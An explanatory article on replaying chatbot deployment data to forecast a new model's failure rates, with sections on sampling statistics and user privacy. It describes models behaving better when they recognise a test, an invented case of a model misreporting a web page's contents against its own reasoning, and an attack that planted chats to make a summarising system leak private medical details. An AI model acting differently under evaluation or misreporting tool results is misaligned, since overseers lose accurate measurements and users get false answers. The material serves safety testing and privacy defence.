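# Using data from deployed AI systems in pre-release testing

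## What deployment data is and where it enters testing

Deployment data, or telemetry, is the record of a released AI system in use. For a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, it consists of the messages people type, the replies they receive, the web searches and other operations the software runs, the feedback users leave, and details such as the time and the version of the model. The model is the trained program that writes the replies. Developers replace the model often, while the product around it (the app, the filters, the search function) can stay much the same. For example, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations from four ChatGPT models that OpenAI released between August 2025 and March 2026.

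Before each swap, the developer has to judge how the new model, called the candidate model, will behave with the product's existing users. Any test the developer runs for this purpose before those users get the model is a pre-release evaluation. Most of these tests start from prompts that someone wrote or selected for the test. OpenAI has started to add tests that start from the old model's deployment data, reasoning that what users asked last month is a fair guide to what they will ask next month.

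### Testing before release

The simplest test is a written prompt. An employee writes a request that the model should refuse, such as one for help with a burglary, and checks the reply against the developer's rules. A few hundred of these prompts make a test set, and because the set stays fixed, the developer can run it on every new model and compare the scores. A benchmark is a larger fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, often made public so that different companies' models can be tested on the same tasks. One example is SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair faults in real software projects.

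In red-teaming, people or other models play the attacker and adapt their approach to the candidate model's replies instead of using a fixed set of prompts. A good red team therefore finds failures that nobody had written a prompt for. Its findings are harder to compare across models because the attackers do something different each time.

Developers combine these methods. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for GPT-5.5, lists a suite of safety evaluations, red-teaming aimed at cybersecurity and biology, and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. The suite included long conversations in which software simulated a user in distress, because some failures emerge only after many exchanges.

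Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, see three weaknesses in conventional tests of this sort. The first is narrow coverage, because a test set contains the failures its writers thought of, and a new model may fail in a way its predecessors never did. The second is that fixed sets become less useful over time. In the GPT-5 system card from August 2025, OpenAI reported that its recent models passed its standard set of forbidden requests almost perfectly, so the scores no longer distinguished better models from worse ones.

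The prompts are also deliberately unrepresentative. Test writers look for requests that are likely to provoke a failure, since they learn little from a prompt that every model handles well. Running five hundred burglary prompts shows how the model handles them, but not how many burglars, novelists and worried homeowners will write to it in a given week.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Exam-style questions and unusually tidy scenarios do not look like messages from ordinary users, and a model that detects the difference may behave better than it would in real use. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model states it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that dangerous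 abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plain-language account of the method in the paper by Williams and colleagues, points out that many of the company's older tests already use real user messages and so avoid this problem. Those tests may still be unrepresentative, because someone chose the messages for their difficulty.

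### One conversation, from record to forecast

An invented example shows how the data travels. On a Friday in March, a man named Daniel asks a chatbot when the pharmacy on his street is open, and names the street. The model searches the web and finds a page that lists hours for Monday to Saturday but not Sunday. It gives him the weekday hours. Daniel then asks about this Sunday, because he needs to collect his daughter's inhaler. The model says the page has no Sunday hours and suggests that he phone the pharmacy. He thanks it and closes the window.

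The developer's servers now hold both questions, both replies, the thanks, the search and the page it returned, along with the time, the model version and Daniel's account number. The search is a tool call, a request from the model to outside software. The servers may also hold the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying. Outsiders generally cannot obtain this in its raw form. The servers don't record what Daniel did next. If he had gone to the pharmacy and found it shut, the developer would know only if he came back to complain.

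Some weeks later, the developer has a candidate model ready and draws a random sample from recent traffic. Williams and colleagues sample individual user messages and give every eligible message the same chance of selection, so a conversation with twenty messages is more likely to contribute to the sample than one with two. This sample includes Daniel's second question.

Software then removes the account number, the name and the street. Removing whatever points to a particular person is called de-identification. The mention of the inhaler probably stays, since the question makes little sense without it.

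The developer then cuts the conversation off after the second question, discarding the old model's last reply and Daniel's thanks. This leaves a prefix, a recorded conversation that stops after a user message so that a model can write the next reply. The prefix still contains the old model's first reply, which the candidate model might have worded differently.

The candidate model receives the prefix much as if Daniel had just sent his message, and continues from there. This step is a replay, and OpenAI calls its version of the whole procedure deployment simulation. The candidate model writes in its chain of thought that the page has no Sunday hours and that many pharmacies open from ten to four. But it replies that, according to the pharmacy's website, the shop is open from ten to four on Sunday. Daniel, who got his answer in March, never sees this reply.

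A grader, which is another model with fixed instructions, reads the reply and labels whether it shows one defined kind of unwanted behaviour, called a failure category. This grader checks for replies that misreport what a tool returned. It compares the candidate model's claim with the page in the prefix and flags the claim. The page is enough to detect this fault, but other faults are visible only in the chain of thought, as when a model presents as certain something it had just described there as a guess.

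Graders find only what their instructions describe, so the developer also runs an audit, searching the new replies for unwanted behaviour that fits no existing category. If the audit finds any, staff define a new category and write a grader for it. They then freeze all the graders' instructions.

Suppose the developer replayed 200,000 prefixes and the grader flagged 90 replies. The failure rate, the share of replies that show a given failure, is 90 in 200,000, or 45 per 100,000. If the old model's rate, from the same grader, was 20 per 100,000, the developer would forecast that the failure will become more than twice as common. The developer can then retrain the candidate model, add a safeguard, postpone the release, or release it anyway and accept the increase.

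If the model is released, the developer checks the forecast last, by drawing a new sample from conversations with the released model and running the frozen graders over it. The graders are frozen because changing their instructions could itself cause a difference between the two figures. If the new figure is 60 per 100,000, the forecast was right that the failure would increase but too low by a factor of 1.33. Williams and colleagues assess both whether the forecast got the direction of change right and how far it was from the observed rate. They also check whether any important kind of failure missing from the list appeared after release. A forecast may be wrong because people started to ask different things, or because the replay differed from the live service in some detail that mattered.

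This kind of failure rate covers only the model. A live product usually has other safeguards, such as filters that block some replies, so OpenAI expected the share of rule-breaking replies in the live GPT-5.5 service to be lower than its pre-release estimates.

The same loop applies to agents, but replaying their runs is riskier. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by reading a company's code, editing files and running programs. The record of one such run is called a trajectory. It can contain hundreds of tool calls, many of which change something outside the conversation. Daniel's pharmacy page was already in the prefix, but an unreleased agent that continues a trajectory may try to delete a file, and the developer has to supply a believable response without letting the agent touch a real file.

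### Three uses that need different samples

Developers can use this data in testing to discover kinds of failure that nobody had listed, to supply test cases, and to estimate how often a failure will occur. In the example, the audit was used for discovery and the count for estimation. Daniel's prefix could also be reused as a test case, since the candidate model failed on it.

Discovery depends on the volume and variety of the data. One clear instance is enough to alert the developer to a new kind of failure, and it makes little difference whether it came from a random sample or an angry user.

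A hard-prompt set is a collection of prompts that caused failures before. OpenAI calls its version Challenging Prompts and keeps a separate set of conversations in which users flagged a factual error. Keeping difficult test cases saves developers from having to find the failures again. The pharmacy failure occurs at a rate of 45 per 100,000, so a developer would have to replay about 1.1 million random prefixes to collect 500 examples. With 500 difficult prefixes already on file, engineers can try a fix and see the same afternoon whether it helped.

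To estimate how often something goes wrong, the developer has to sample messages without regard to whether anything did. The developer divides the number of failures by the total number of messages sampled, and most of that total should be ordinary requests, such as those for recipes and cover letters.

A score on hard prompts therefore cannot stand in for a failure rate. Suppose that a fraction *w* of all messages are hard ones, that the model fails on a share *h* of those, and that it fails on a share *e* of the easier remainder. Its failure rate in ordinary use is

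*w* × *h* + (1 − *w*) × *e*

A hard-prompt set measures something close to *h*. It leaves out both *w* and *e*. With invented figures for one million messages, of which 1,000 are hard:

| | Failures on the 1,000 hard messages | Failures on the other 999,000 | Failure rate in all use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 200 (20%) | about 100 (0.01%) | 30 per 100,000 |
| Candidate model | 100 (10%) | about 400 (0.04%) | 50 per 100,000 |

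The candidate model fails half as often on the hard prompts but two-thirds more often in ordinary use, because a slightly higher failure rate on 999,000 easy messages adds more failures than the large improvement on 1,000 hard ones removes. An engineer checking whether last month's repair worked needs the 10% failure rate on hard prompts, and whoever decides on the release also needs the overall rate of 50 failures per 100,000 messages.

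OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.5 card that error rates on its hard prompts "are not representative of average production traffic." *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model OpenAI released in September 2026, repeats the warning and adds that error rates on conversations users had flagged should be much higher than the true rates in service. Comparisons between models can also be biased. Some of the Astra card's attack prompts came from attempts to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so OpenAI expected those models to do worse on them. A test set built from one model's failures is hard for that model by construction, and a successor can score better on it merely by failing on different prompts.

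Random samples, however, often miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing even one case. Those odds are too low to rely on when a failure could do great harm, such as giving usable instructions for a weapon, so written prompts and red teams remain the better tools for testing such failures. They can establish whether someone can get the model to fail in this way, though they don't estimate how many people will try.

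## Recording and sampling user interactions

A developer can reuse a conversation months later only if the log kept enough of it. Most logging is for monitoring a live service for crashes, delays and cost, which engineers can do without storing what users typed.

### What a usable record contains

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes a common format for the records software keeps of its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines what a span, the record of one operation, can contain when that operation is a call to a model. The only required fields for every call are the kind of operation and the name of the provider. The conventions recommend several more, including the exact model version and the number of tokens (the fragments in which models process text). Software records the messages only if someone turns that option on, and OpenTelemetry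 warns that they are likely to contain sensitive information.

With those defaults, the record of Daniel's question about Sunday would show a chat call of a few hundred tokens that ended normally, even if the model had invented Sunday hours.

| Field | Status in the conventions | What the developer loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Opt-in | The prefix, and so anything to replay |
| System prompt (standing instructions that a company places before the user's first message) | Opt-in | The rules the old model was working under |
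| Tool definitions | Opt-in | The list of tools the model could have called |
| Tool calls and results | Part of the messages, with separate fields as well | The evidence that a reply misreports a result |
| Exact model version | Recommended | A fair comparison between versions |
| Conversation identifier | Required when available | The link between a reply and what the user did next |
| Time | Part of every span | The date the model was working with, and the choice of sampling period |
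| Ratings, retries and edits | No dedicated field | The user's reaction |

Some of these losses are easy to overlook. Suppose Daniel had been using a pharmacy chain's chatbot, with a system prompt that restricted it to the chain's database. A candidate model that continued his conversation without that instruction might search the web instead, and the test would measure the failure rate of a setup that isn't deployed. The date also matters because he asked about "this Sunday" and pharmacies close on some holidays.

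The model version has two fields, one for the model requested and one for the model that replied. OpenTelemetry gives "gpt-4" as an example of the first and "gpt-4-0613" of the second. Providers often point a general name such as "gpt-4" to a newer version, so a log with only the requested name can mix replies from different models.

Tool results need similar care. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the fuller list of fields, has a separate field for a tool's result, but it covers only calls that succeeded. After a failed search, the developer needs the message history to see what the model received and to catch a model that claims to have found something anyway. The conventions also let software shorten the stored messages, which can make a sensible reply look invented if the page that supported it was cut.

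A conversation identifier is more useful for finding what followed a recorded call than for reconstructing the prefix. Each call to a model normally includes the earlier messages, so one complete record can supply a whole prefix. But the user's next message, which might say that the answer was wrong, arrives in a different call, and the identifier links the two. Sentry's *Build AI agent evals from production conversations*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring software, instructs developers to attach the same identifier to every request in a chat so that they can export the whole conversation.

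The guide then builds each test record from the user's first message and the model's last reply. Daniel's record would pair his general question about opening hours with the reply that the page has no Sunday hours. That would look like a poor answer, although the model had answered his first question correctly and was replying to his second. Sentry also has a command that exports the conversation turn by turn, and building a prefix requires that export.

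Retries and edits create branches. When a user asks for another attempt, the service has two replies to the same message, and when a user rewrites a question, it has two versions of the question. If the log keeps only the branch the user continued, it loses the rejected reply, which is more likely to contain a failure. A developer has to add fields to record retries and edits. For ratings, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* provides a partial substitute by defining an event that attaches a score to a particular reply by its identifier. The event is meant for evaluation results, but an application could store a thumbs-down the same way. OpenTelemetry still marks these conventions as in development, so the fields may change.

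Gaps in the log also change who is in the sample. Sentry advises developers to stop recording messages only where an application handles sensitive data, and later to drop every conversation missing its first message or last reply. Both steps are reasonable, but together they remove sensitive conversations, such as those about illness or debt, from the test data. A developer who forgets this will describe the remaining conversations as typical use. Users who opt out of data use are also missing from the sample.

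Busy services may discard records at random to save money. If the software keeps one request in ten and selects each request independently, it will keep both requests from a two-request conversation only 1% of the time. Sampling whole conversations by their identifiers keeps the requests together. Either way, the developer has to record the sampling rate, because any later estimate depends on it.

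### Replies, conversations and users

After collecting the records, the developer has to choose whether to sample replies, conversations or users, and the choice affects what a failure rate means. Fifty failures in 100,000 replies might come from fifty people who each got one bad answer, or from one person whose delusion the model encouraged fifty times over several weeks. The rate per reply is the same in both cases, and only a rate per user distinguishes them.

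Sampling individual user messages, as Williams and colleagues do, draws more messages from long conversations. This suits a forecast of how many bad replies a model will write, because the released model will also write more replies in long conversations. It is less suitable for forecasting how many people will encounter a failure.

Replies to the same user tend to resemble one another. Someone who asks about Portuguese tax law may well ask about it again later, and a model that handles the first question badly will probably handle the second badly too. The resemblance is often stronger within a conversation. If the model misreads a contract in its third reply, it may repeat the mistake in the next five, and those five replies add less information than five replies to different users would.

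Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which such clustering increases the variance of an estimate. Suppose the developer reads *m* replies from each user. Each reply has variance σ², and any two replies to the same user have correlation ρ. If the replies were independent, the variance of their sum would be *m*σ². The correlated pairs add *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ². Dividing the total by *m*σ² gives

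design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

If a sample has 100,000 replies, ten from each of 10,000 users, and the correlation between replies from the same user is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. The sample is equivalent to about 69,000 independent replies. With 100 replies from each of 1,000 users, the design effect rises to 5.95 and the sample is equivalent to about 17,000 independent replies.

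The formula applies when every user contributes the same number of replies, but a few heavy users often account for much of the traffic. Suppose 9,000 users contribute one reply each and 1,000 contribute 91 each. The average is still ten replies per user, but *m* should be the average weighted by each user's number of replies, which is about 83. The 100,000 replies then provide about as much information as 20,000 independent ones.

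Clustering matters little when a developer samples individual messages from a very large service, because few people will appear more than once in 100,000 random messages from hundreds of millions of users. It matters when a company has only a few hundred customers, or when a developer samples whole conversations and grades every reply.

### Uniform and stratified samples

In a uniform sample, every item has the same chance of selection, so the share of failures in the sample estimates the share in all use without adjustment. According to OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, coverage can then grow with computing power, because the developer can simulate more traffic without writing more tests.

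Chance affects even a uniform sample. In the last section's example, the developer found 90 failures in 200,000 replies. Counts of rare, independent events vary by roughly their square root, here 9.5, so the rate of 45 per 100,000 could easily be off by 5. After release, the rate was 60 per 100,000. If that rate also came from 200,000 replies, it represents 120 failures, and the difference of 30 has a standard deviation of about 14.5. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 25. The forecast was probably too low, but the samples are too small to determine by how much.

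Uniform samples also contain few examples of anything rare. If agent runs make up 2% of conversations, a uniform sample of 10,000 conversations has only about 200 agent runs. In a stratified sample, the developer divides the records into groups, called strata, by features such as language, product or conversation length, and draws a chosen number from each. Making agent runs a separate group guarantees enough of them to study, but the combined sample no longer resembles ordinary use.

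Weights correct for this. The statisticians Horvitz and Thompson described the general method in 1952. If item *i* had a chance π*ᵢ* of selection, and *yᵢ* is 1 when it contains a failure and 0 when it doesn't, the estimated number of failures in all the records is

sum of *yᵢ* / π*ᵢ* over the items in the sample

The total number of failures can be estimated from a sample by weighting each sampled failure by 1/πᵢ, where πᵢ is its probability of selection. A failure with a one-in-four chance of selection counts as four, because on average three similar failures go unselected for each one selected. The estimate is right on average because each failure has probability πᵢ of adding 1/πᵢ to the total, so its average contribution is one.

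Suppose a developer has 980,000 ordinary chats and 20,000 agent runs, reads 5,000 of each, and finds 5 failures in the chats and 50 in the agent runs. Dividing 55 by 10,000 gives 550 failures per 100,000, which is far too high because agent runs make up half the sample but only 2% of the traffic. Each chat had a 1-in-196 chance of selection and each agent run a 1-in-4 chance, so each failure found in a chat counts as 196 and each found in an agent run counts as 4. The weighted total is 5 × 196 + 50 × 4 = 1,180 failures in a million conversations, or 118 per 100,000.

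The same arithmetic can turn a sample of messages into an estimate about conversations. A conversation with twenty user messages is ten times as likely to enter the sample as one with two, so it gets a tenth of the weight.

Weighting a sample requires knowing each item's chance of selection, which must be above zero. Sentry recommends sorting conversations by token count and starting with the largest, since those are often where an agent is struggling. This is a sensible way to find difficult test cases, but if the developer takes only the top thousand, all shorter conversations have no chance of selection, and weighting cannot correct for their absence.

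### Letting a classifier choose what to read

Reading conversations takes the most time or computing power, whether a person or a large model does it. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, can score every conversation with little computing power and flag those that look suspicious, so the readers can spend more of their time on them.

How much this helps depends on the goal. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 conversations contain a failure, and a classifier flags 10,000 conversations, including 80 of the 100 with a failure. The developer can read up to 10,000 conversations and assumes that the readers make no mistakes.

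If 100 of a million conversations contain a failure and the developer reads 10,000 at random, each conversation has a 1-in-100 chance of selection, so each failure found counts as 100 in the estimate. The readers will find one failure on average, but quite often they will find none and estimate zero, or find two and estimate 200. Each failure adds (1 − π)/π to the variance of the estimate, where π is the chance of selection (very nearly so for samples of a fixed size). Here that is 99 per failure, or 9,900 in total, which gives a standard deviation of about 100, so the typical error is about as large as the true count.

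Now suppose the developer reads 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged conversations. The 80 flagged failures each have a 1-in-2 chance of selection and add 1 to the variance, for a total of 80. The 20 failures that the classifier missed each have a 1-in-198 chance and add 197, for a total of 3,940, which is nearly all of the variance. The standard deviation is the square root of 4,020, or about 63.

| Conversations read | Failures found on average | Standard deviation of the estimated total |
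|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | 1 | 100 |
| 5,000 flagged, 5,000 unflagged | 40 | 63 |
| 1,700 flagged, 8,300 unflagged | 14 | 52 |
| All 10,000 flagged | 80 | None, but the total leaves out the 20 missed failures |

The classifier is far more useful for finding failures than for estimating how common they are. Splitting the reading evenly between flagged and unflagged conversations finds 40 times as many failures as reading at random. To estimate the failure rate as precisely by reading at random, a developer would need to read about 24,000 conversations, so the classifier reduces the reading needed for an estimate by a little over half. The best split for estimation assigns most of the reading to unflagged conversations, where readers will almost always find no failures.

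The estimate also usually falls near one of two values, which the standard deviation of 63 does not show. About nine times in ten, the readers find none of the 20 missed failures, and the estimate is near 80. In most of the remaining cases they find one, which counts as 198, and the estimate rises to about 280. The estimates average 100, but hardly any are close to that. Reading only the flagged conversations would give 80, which is closer to the truth than most of the alternatives, but the developer could not tell whether the classifier had missed 20 failures or 2,000.

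Improving the classifier reduces this error more than reading more flagged conversations does. If the classifier caught 95 of the 100 failures and still flagged 10,000 conversations, the even split would have a standard deviation of about 33.

OpenAI calls its method of this kind LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively). It combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth evaluating. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A logistic classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Running it on a million conversations takes almost no compute. A reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, analyzes each conversation far more thoroughly but uses far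 more compute.

A recursive search with these parts typically starts by computing an embedding for every conversation. The reasoning model then reads a small first batch and labels the failures. Software fits the logistic classifier to those labels by choosing weights that give failures high probabilities and other conversations low ones. The classifier scores the unread conversations, and the reasoning model reads and labels a new batch drawn mainly from those with high scores. Software refits the classifier with the new labels, and the cycle repeats. With each round, the classifier gets closer to the judgement of the reasoning model, which takes more compute to run.

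The first batch of conversations reviewed may contain too few failures to train a classifier. If there are 100 failures in a million conversations, a random sample of 10,000 will include about one, and a classifier can't learn much from a single example. Developers can instead start with user complaints or failures in earlier models. The classifier will then find more failures like those, but it may give unfamiliar kinds of failure a low score in every round.

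Including some randomly chosen conversations in each batch helps with this and also makes an estimate possible. If the reasoning model reads only the highest-scoring conversations, the others have no chance of selection, so their Horvitz-Thompson weights are undefined. The developer can compute the weights if the software draws each conversation with a known probability that rises with its score and saves each round's probabilities before refitting the classifier.

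### How rare a failure a sample can catch

A uniform sample can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs at rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent replies contain none is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, or about *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so a failure with a rate of 3/*n* has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a sample of 100,000 replies, that rate is 3 failures per 100,000 replies.

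If a developer grades 100,000 replies and finds no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 per 100,000, at 95% confidence. For a service that writes a billion replies a week, that would allow up to 30,000 failures a week. Each halving of that limit requires doubling the sample. Developers have to extrapolate to estimate the rates of failures too rare to appear in the sample.

OpenAI drew roughly 100,000 conversations at random from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users had shared voluntarily, and graded new replies for 19 categories of failure. In a sample of that size, a failure that occurs at a rate of 3 per 100,000 has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once. If all 19 categories occurred independently at exactly that rate, the chance of seeing every one would be 0.95 to the power of 19, or about 38%. A developer who checks many categories can expect to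 miss one or two that occur at about this rate.

Clustering raises the limit. With the earlier design effect of 1.45, 100,000 replies provide about as much information as 69,000 independent ones, so the rule gives a limit of roughly 4.3 per 100,000 instead of 3. Graders that miss some failures raise it further. If a grader detects four in five failures, a failure has to be a quarter more common to have the same chance of appearing in the results.

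### Ratings and complaints

User ratings can reduce the work of finding failures, because users have already marked some bad replies. But a user has to notice a failure, mind it enough to react, and know where the rating button is, and each of these steps filters out some failures more than others.

Whether users report a failure depends mostly on whether they notice it. Anyone who clicks on a dead link will notice it, but a user given invented Sunday hours for a pharmacy would probably thank the model and might even rate the reply highly. Users also have no reason to report a failure they wanted, such as instructions for a burglary, while someone who is refused an answer to an innocent question about locks may well complain.

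This can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose users report 5% of obvious failures and 0.1% of hidden ones:

| | Obvious failures | Hidden failures | All failures | Expected complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 51 |
| New model | 400 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 22 |

Complaints fall by more than half while failures rise by a fifth. Weighting can't correct this mismatch, because the developer doesn't know how likely a given failure is to lead to a complaint, and for failures that nobody notices the chance is zero. Developers who train a model on such user ratings reward it for being more pleasing instead of more accurate.

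Retries and edits come from more people than ratings do, since users make them for their own purposes, but they are harder to interpret. A user may ask for a second version of a poem because they disliked the first, or because they liked it and want another.

On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using reasoning models to read conversations and detect subtle signs in users' messages that a reply didn't help, even when the user was unaware that anything had gone wrong. This catches failures that ratings would miss, and it doesn't require users to press a button. However, it works only if the user writes something after the failure, so it misses cases where someone reads a false answer, believes it and leaves.

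Once a complaint reveals a new kind of failure, the developer can write a grader for it and run that grader on a random sample of conversations, which will include those of people who never complained.

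## Protecting users whose conversations are reused

A random sample includes people who never complained or offered their conversation to anyone. Daniel's question, which still mentions his daughter's inhaler, has become test material for a model he has never used. The developer can strip identifying details from the text, ask users for permission, and keep staff from reading what they wrote. These protections work fairly well when the developer wants only statistics about use, but they are weaker for replay, which needs the user's own words.

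### What de-identification leaves behind

De-identification software looks for direct identifiers such as names, phone numbers, email addresses and account numbers. Some programs search for fixed patterns, and others use a model trained to recognise names. Neither kind finds every identifier. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) notes that the documentation for Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool, acknowledges this limitation.

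Even perfect software would leave details that identify someone in combination. Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and gender together were enough to single out 87% of the US population. Suppose Daniel mentions his town of 200,000 people, his school-age daughter, her inhaler and his job. If one resident in eight has a school-age daughter, 25,000 people fit the description. If one in ten of those daughters uses an inhaler, 2,500 remain. If one adult in 250 holds his job, about ten remain, and a neighbour could probably pick him out.

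A statistician can help protect patients in a table of records by replacing each birth date with a year and each postcode with a region. A conversation has no columns, so the revealing detail may be in any sentence. Removing every personal circumstance would protect the user, but it would also leave a message that no real user would send.

### How well models identify authors

Until recently, identifying the author of an anonymous text took hours. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how far language models reduce that work in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names, handles and links. An agent with web search then tried to identify the person. It correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67%) and named the wrong person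 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

In a larger test, the researchers searched for the accounts of 987 LinkedIn users among about 89,000 Hacker News users. One model extracted biographical details, software compared embeddings to find the 100 most similar accounts, and stronger models picked a match and gave a confidence level. When the confidence threshold was set so that 99% of the matches were correct, this method found 45.1% of the accounts, while an older statistical method found 0.1%.

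These people had linked their accounts publicly, so they had made little effort to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may overstate how many ordinary users a model could identify. They also tested the agent on interview transcripts, which are closer to chat logs. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had published partly redacted transcripts of an AI interviewing 125 scientists. The agent tried to identify the 33 who had discussed their past research, and it named 11 of them. The researchers judged nine of those names correct, but they had to check by hand and could not be certain. Scientists publish papers about the projects they describe, which makes them easier to find than a user who asks about pharmacy hours.

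People are easier to identify when more of their text is available. When the same researchers matched Reddit users across film forums, accepting 10% wrong matches, they identified 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more of the same films. But a developer needs to know which conversations belong to the same user to estimate how many people encounter a failure. Replacing the account number with a random code preserves that link, but it also keeps years of one person's messages together for anyone who gets hold of the data.

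A model can also infer private facts about a user it cannot name. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, drew 240 profiles from a US health survey and had a model play each person in a chat about their troubles. They told it to treat personal information as private and to deflect sensitive questions. Another model then read only the chat and tried to recover 21 attributes, including age, occupation and severity of depression. It could infer between 33% and 41% of each profile, and its first guess at an inferred attribute was right 76.5% of the time. All but one of the conversations revealed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, and longer conversations did not reveal markedly more. Real people may be more or less guarded than a model given a profile to play.

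Records of real use suggest that many conversations contain such material. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them. Health was the most common topic in the resulting 138,000 conversations (10.1%), followed by finance (9.4%). By mid-2025, most participants were disclosing personal data. The participants were regular users with at least 100 conversations each, and were willing to share them with researchers.

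*PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey by Zufferey and colleagues in which chatbot users said they rarely shared most kinds of personal data, apart from details about their work and education. Users may be under-reporting, for example by not counting a question about an inhaler as sharing health data.

### Permission

Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which are meant for conversations users do not want kept. OpenAI turns the model-improvement setting on by default for personal accounts, so users who have never opened the settings page count as having allowed this use. Since late 2025, Anthropic has asked people on its consumer plans to choose whether to allow it.

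This kind of permission covers training, testing and research together, and few users could explain what replay is. It also comes only from the person typing. Daniel can agree to the reuse of his own messages, but they also mention his daughter's asthma, and other people write to chatbots about their spouses, patients and employees.

### Summaries instead of conversations

A developer can learn what people use a model for without having employees read their messages. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Anthropic in which a model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Software turns the answers into embeddings, groups similar ones into clusters, and discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. Another model writes a title and short description for each remaining cluster,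 again without private details, and a last model removes any descriptions that still reveal them. Staff see the remaining descriptions and the counts.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 invented chats with known topics, and it assigned 94% to the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no cluster description with private information. But they could not prove that the system protects privacy, because most of its layers depend on models following instructions.

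In OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, by contrast, software first removed identifying details, and models then sorted the messages into predefined categories, with up to 333 labels in a set, according to Annamalai and colleagues. OpenAI published only results that combined at least 100 users. This design leaks less than free-text descriptions do because a fixed label cannot repeat a sentence from someone's chat, but fixed labels also cannot reveal a kind of use that nobody had thought to list.

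Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio. They added invented medical chats to real ones from the public WildChat collection, then tried to learn the disease in each invented chat from the published descriptions. Their attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted chats designed to join the target's cluster and make the models repeat what the target wrote.

When Claude models ran the system on data containing 1,000 real chats, the attacker named the right disease for 39% of targets. An educated guess without the descriptions was right for 22%. An attacker who answered only when a description contained the disease answered for 17% of targets and was right every time. As the data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 chats, the success rate of an attacker who knew five symptoms fell from 26% of targets to 2%.

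The model that checks the descriptions provided no protection. Across the model families tested, it passed all 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease, and it gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender are common information.

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. In 2026 the company let three outside research groups run studies through the system, each on about 250,000 conversations, and published the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published descriptions and failed. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source program, and Anthropic plans to substantially raise the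 minimum number of users per cluster.

Anthropic considers it possible but impractical for an attacker to plant chats. It announces the sampling period only after a study ends, draws conversations at random, and has staff review each description before release. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not cover this kind of attacker, and that a researcher's acquaintance might know a study's design in advance.

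Such an attack seems unlikely to work against Anthropic. If a service had 100 million conversations in the period and a study drew 250,000, a given target conversation would have a 1-in-400 chance of being in the data. An attacker who needed 49 planted chats in the sample would have to submit about 20,000. But the attack shows that a model's approval of a description is poor evidence that the description is safe to publish.

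### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what a system publishes. Let *x* and *x′* be two sets of conversations that are identical except that one contains Daniel's conversation and the other doesn't. Let *M* be the procedure that turns a set into published results, with some randomness in it. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition: *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible group of results *E*,

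Pr[*M*(*x*) in *E*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) in *E*] + δ

A small ε means strong protection. At ε = 1, a result that would have had a 1% chance of appearing without Daniel's conversation can have at most about a 2.7% chance with it, plus δ, a small allowance that is usually far below one in a thousand. An observer who sees that result learns little about whether his conversation was included. The protection holds whatever the observer already knows about Daniel.

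The usual way to achieve this for a count is to add random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε. This would barely reduce the precision of a developer's published failure rates. The earlier count of 90 failures already had a standard deviation of about 9.5 from chance, and the noise at ε = 1 would raise that to about 9.6. This assumes one reply per user. If one person could contribute 20 replies, protecting that person would require 20 times as much noise, with a standard deviation of 28 at ε = 1.

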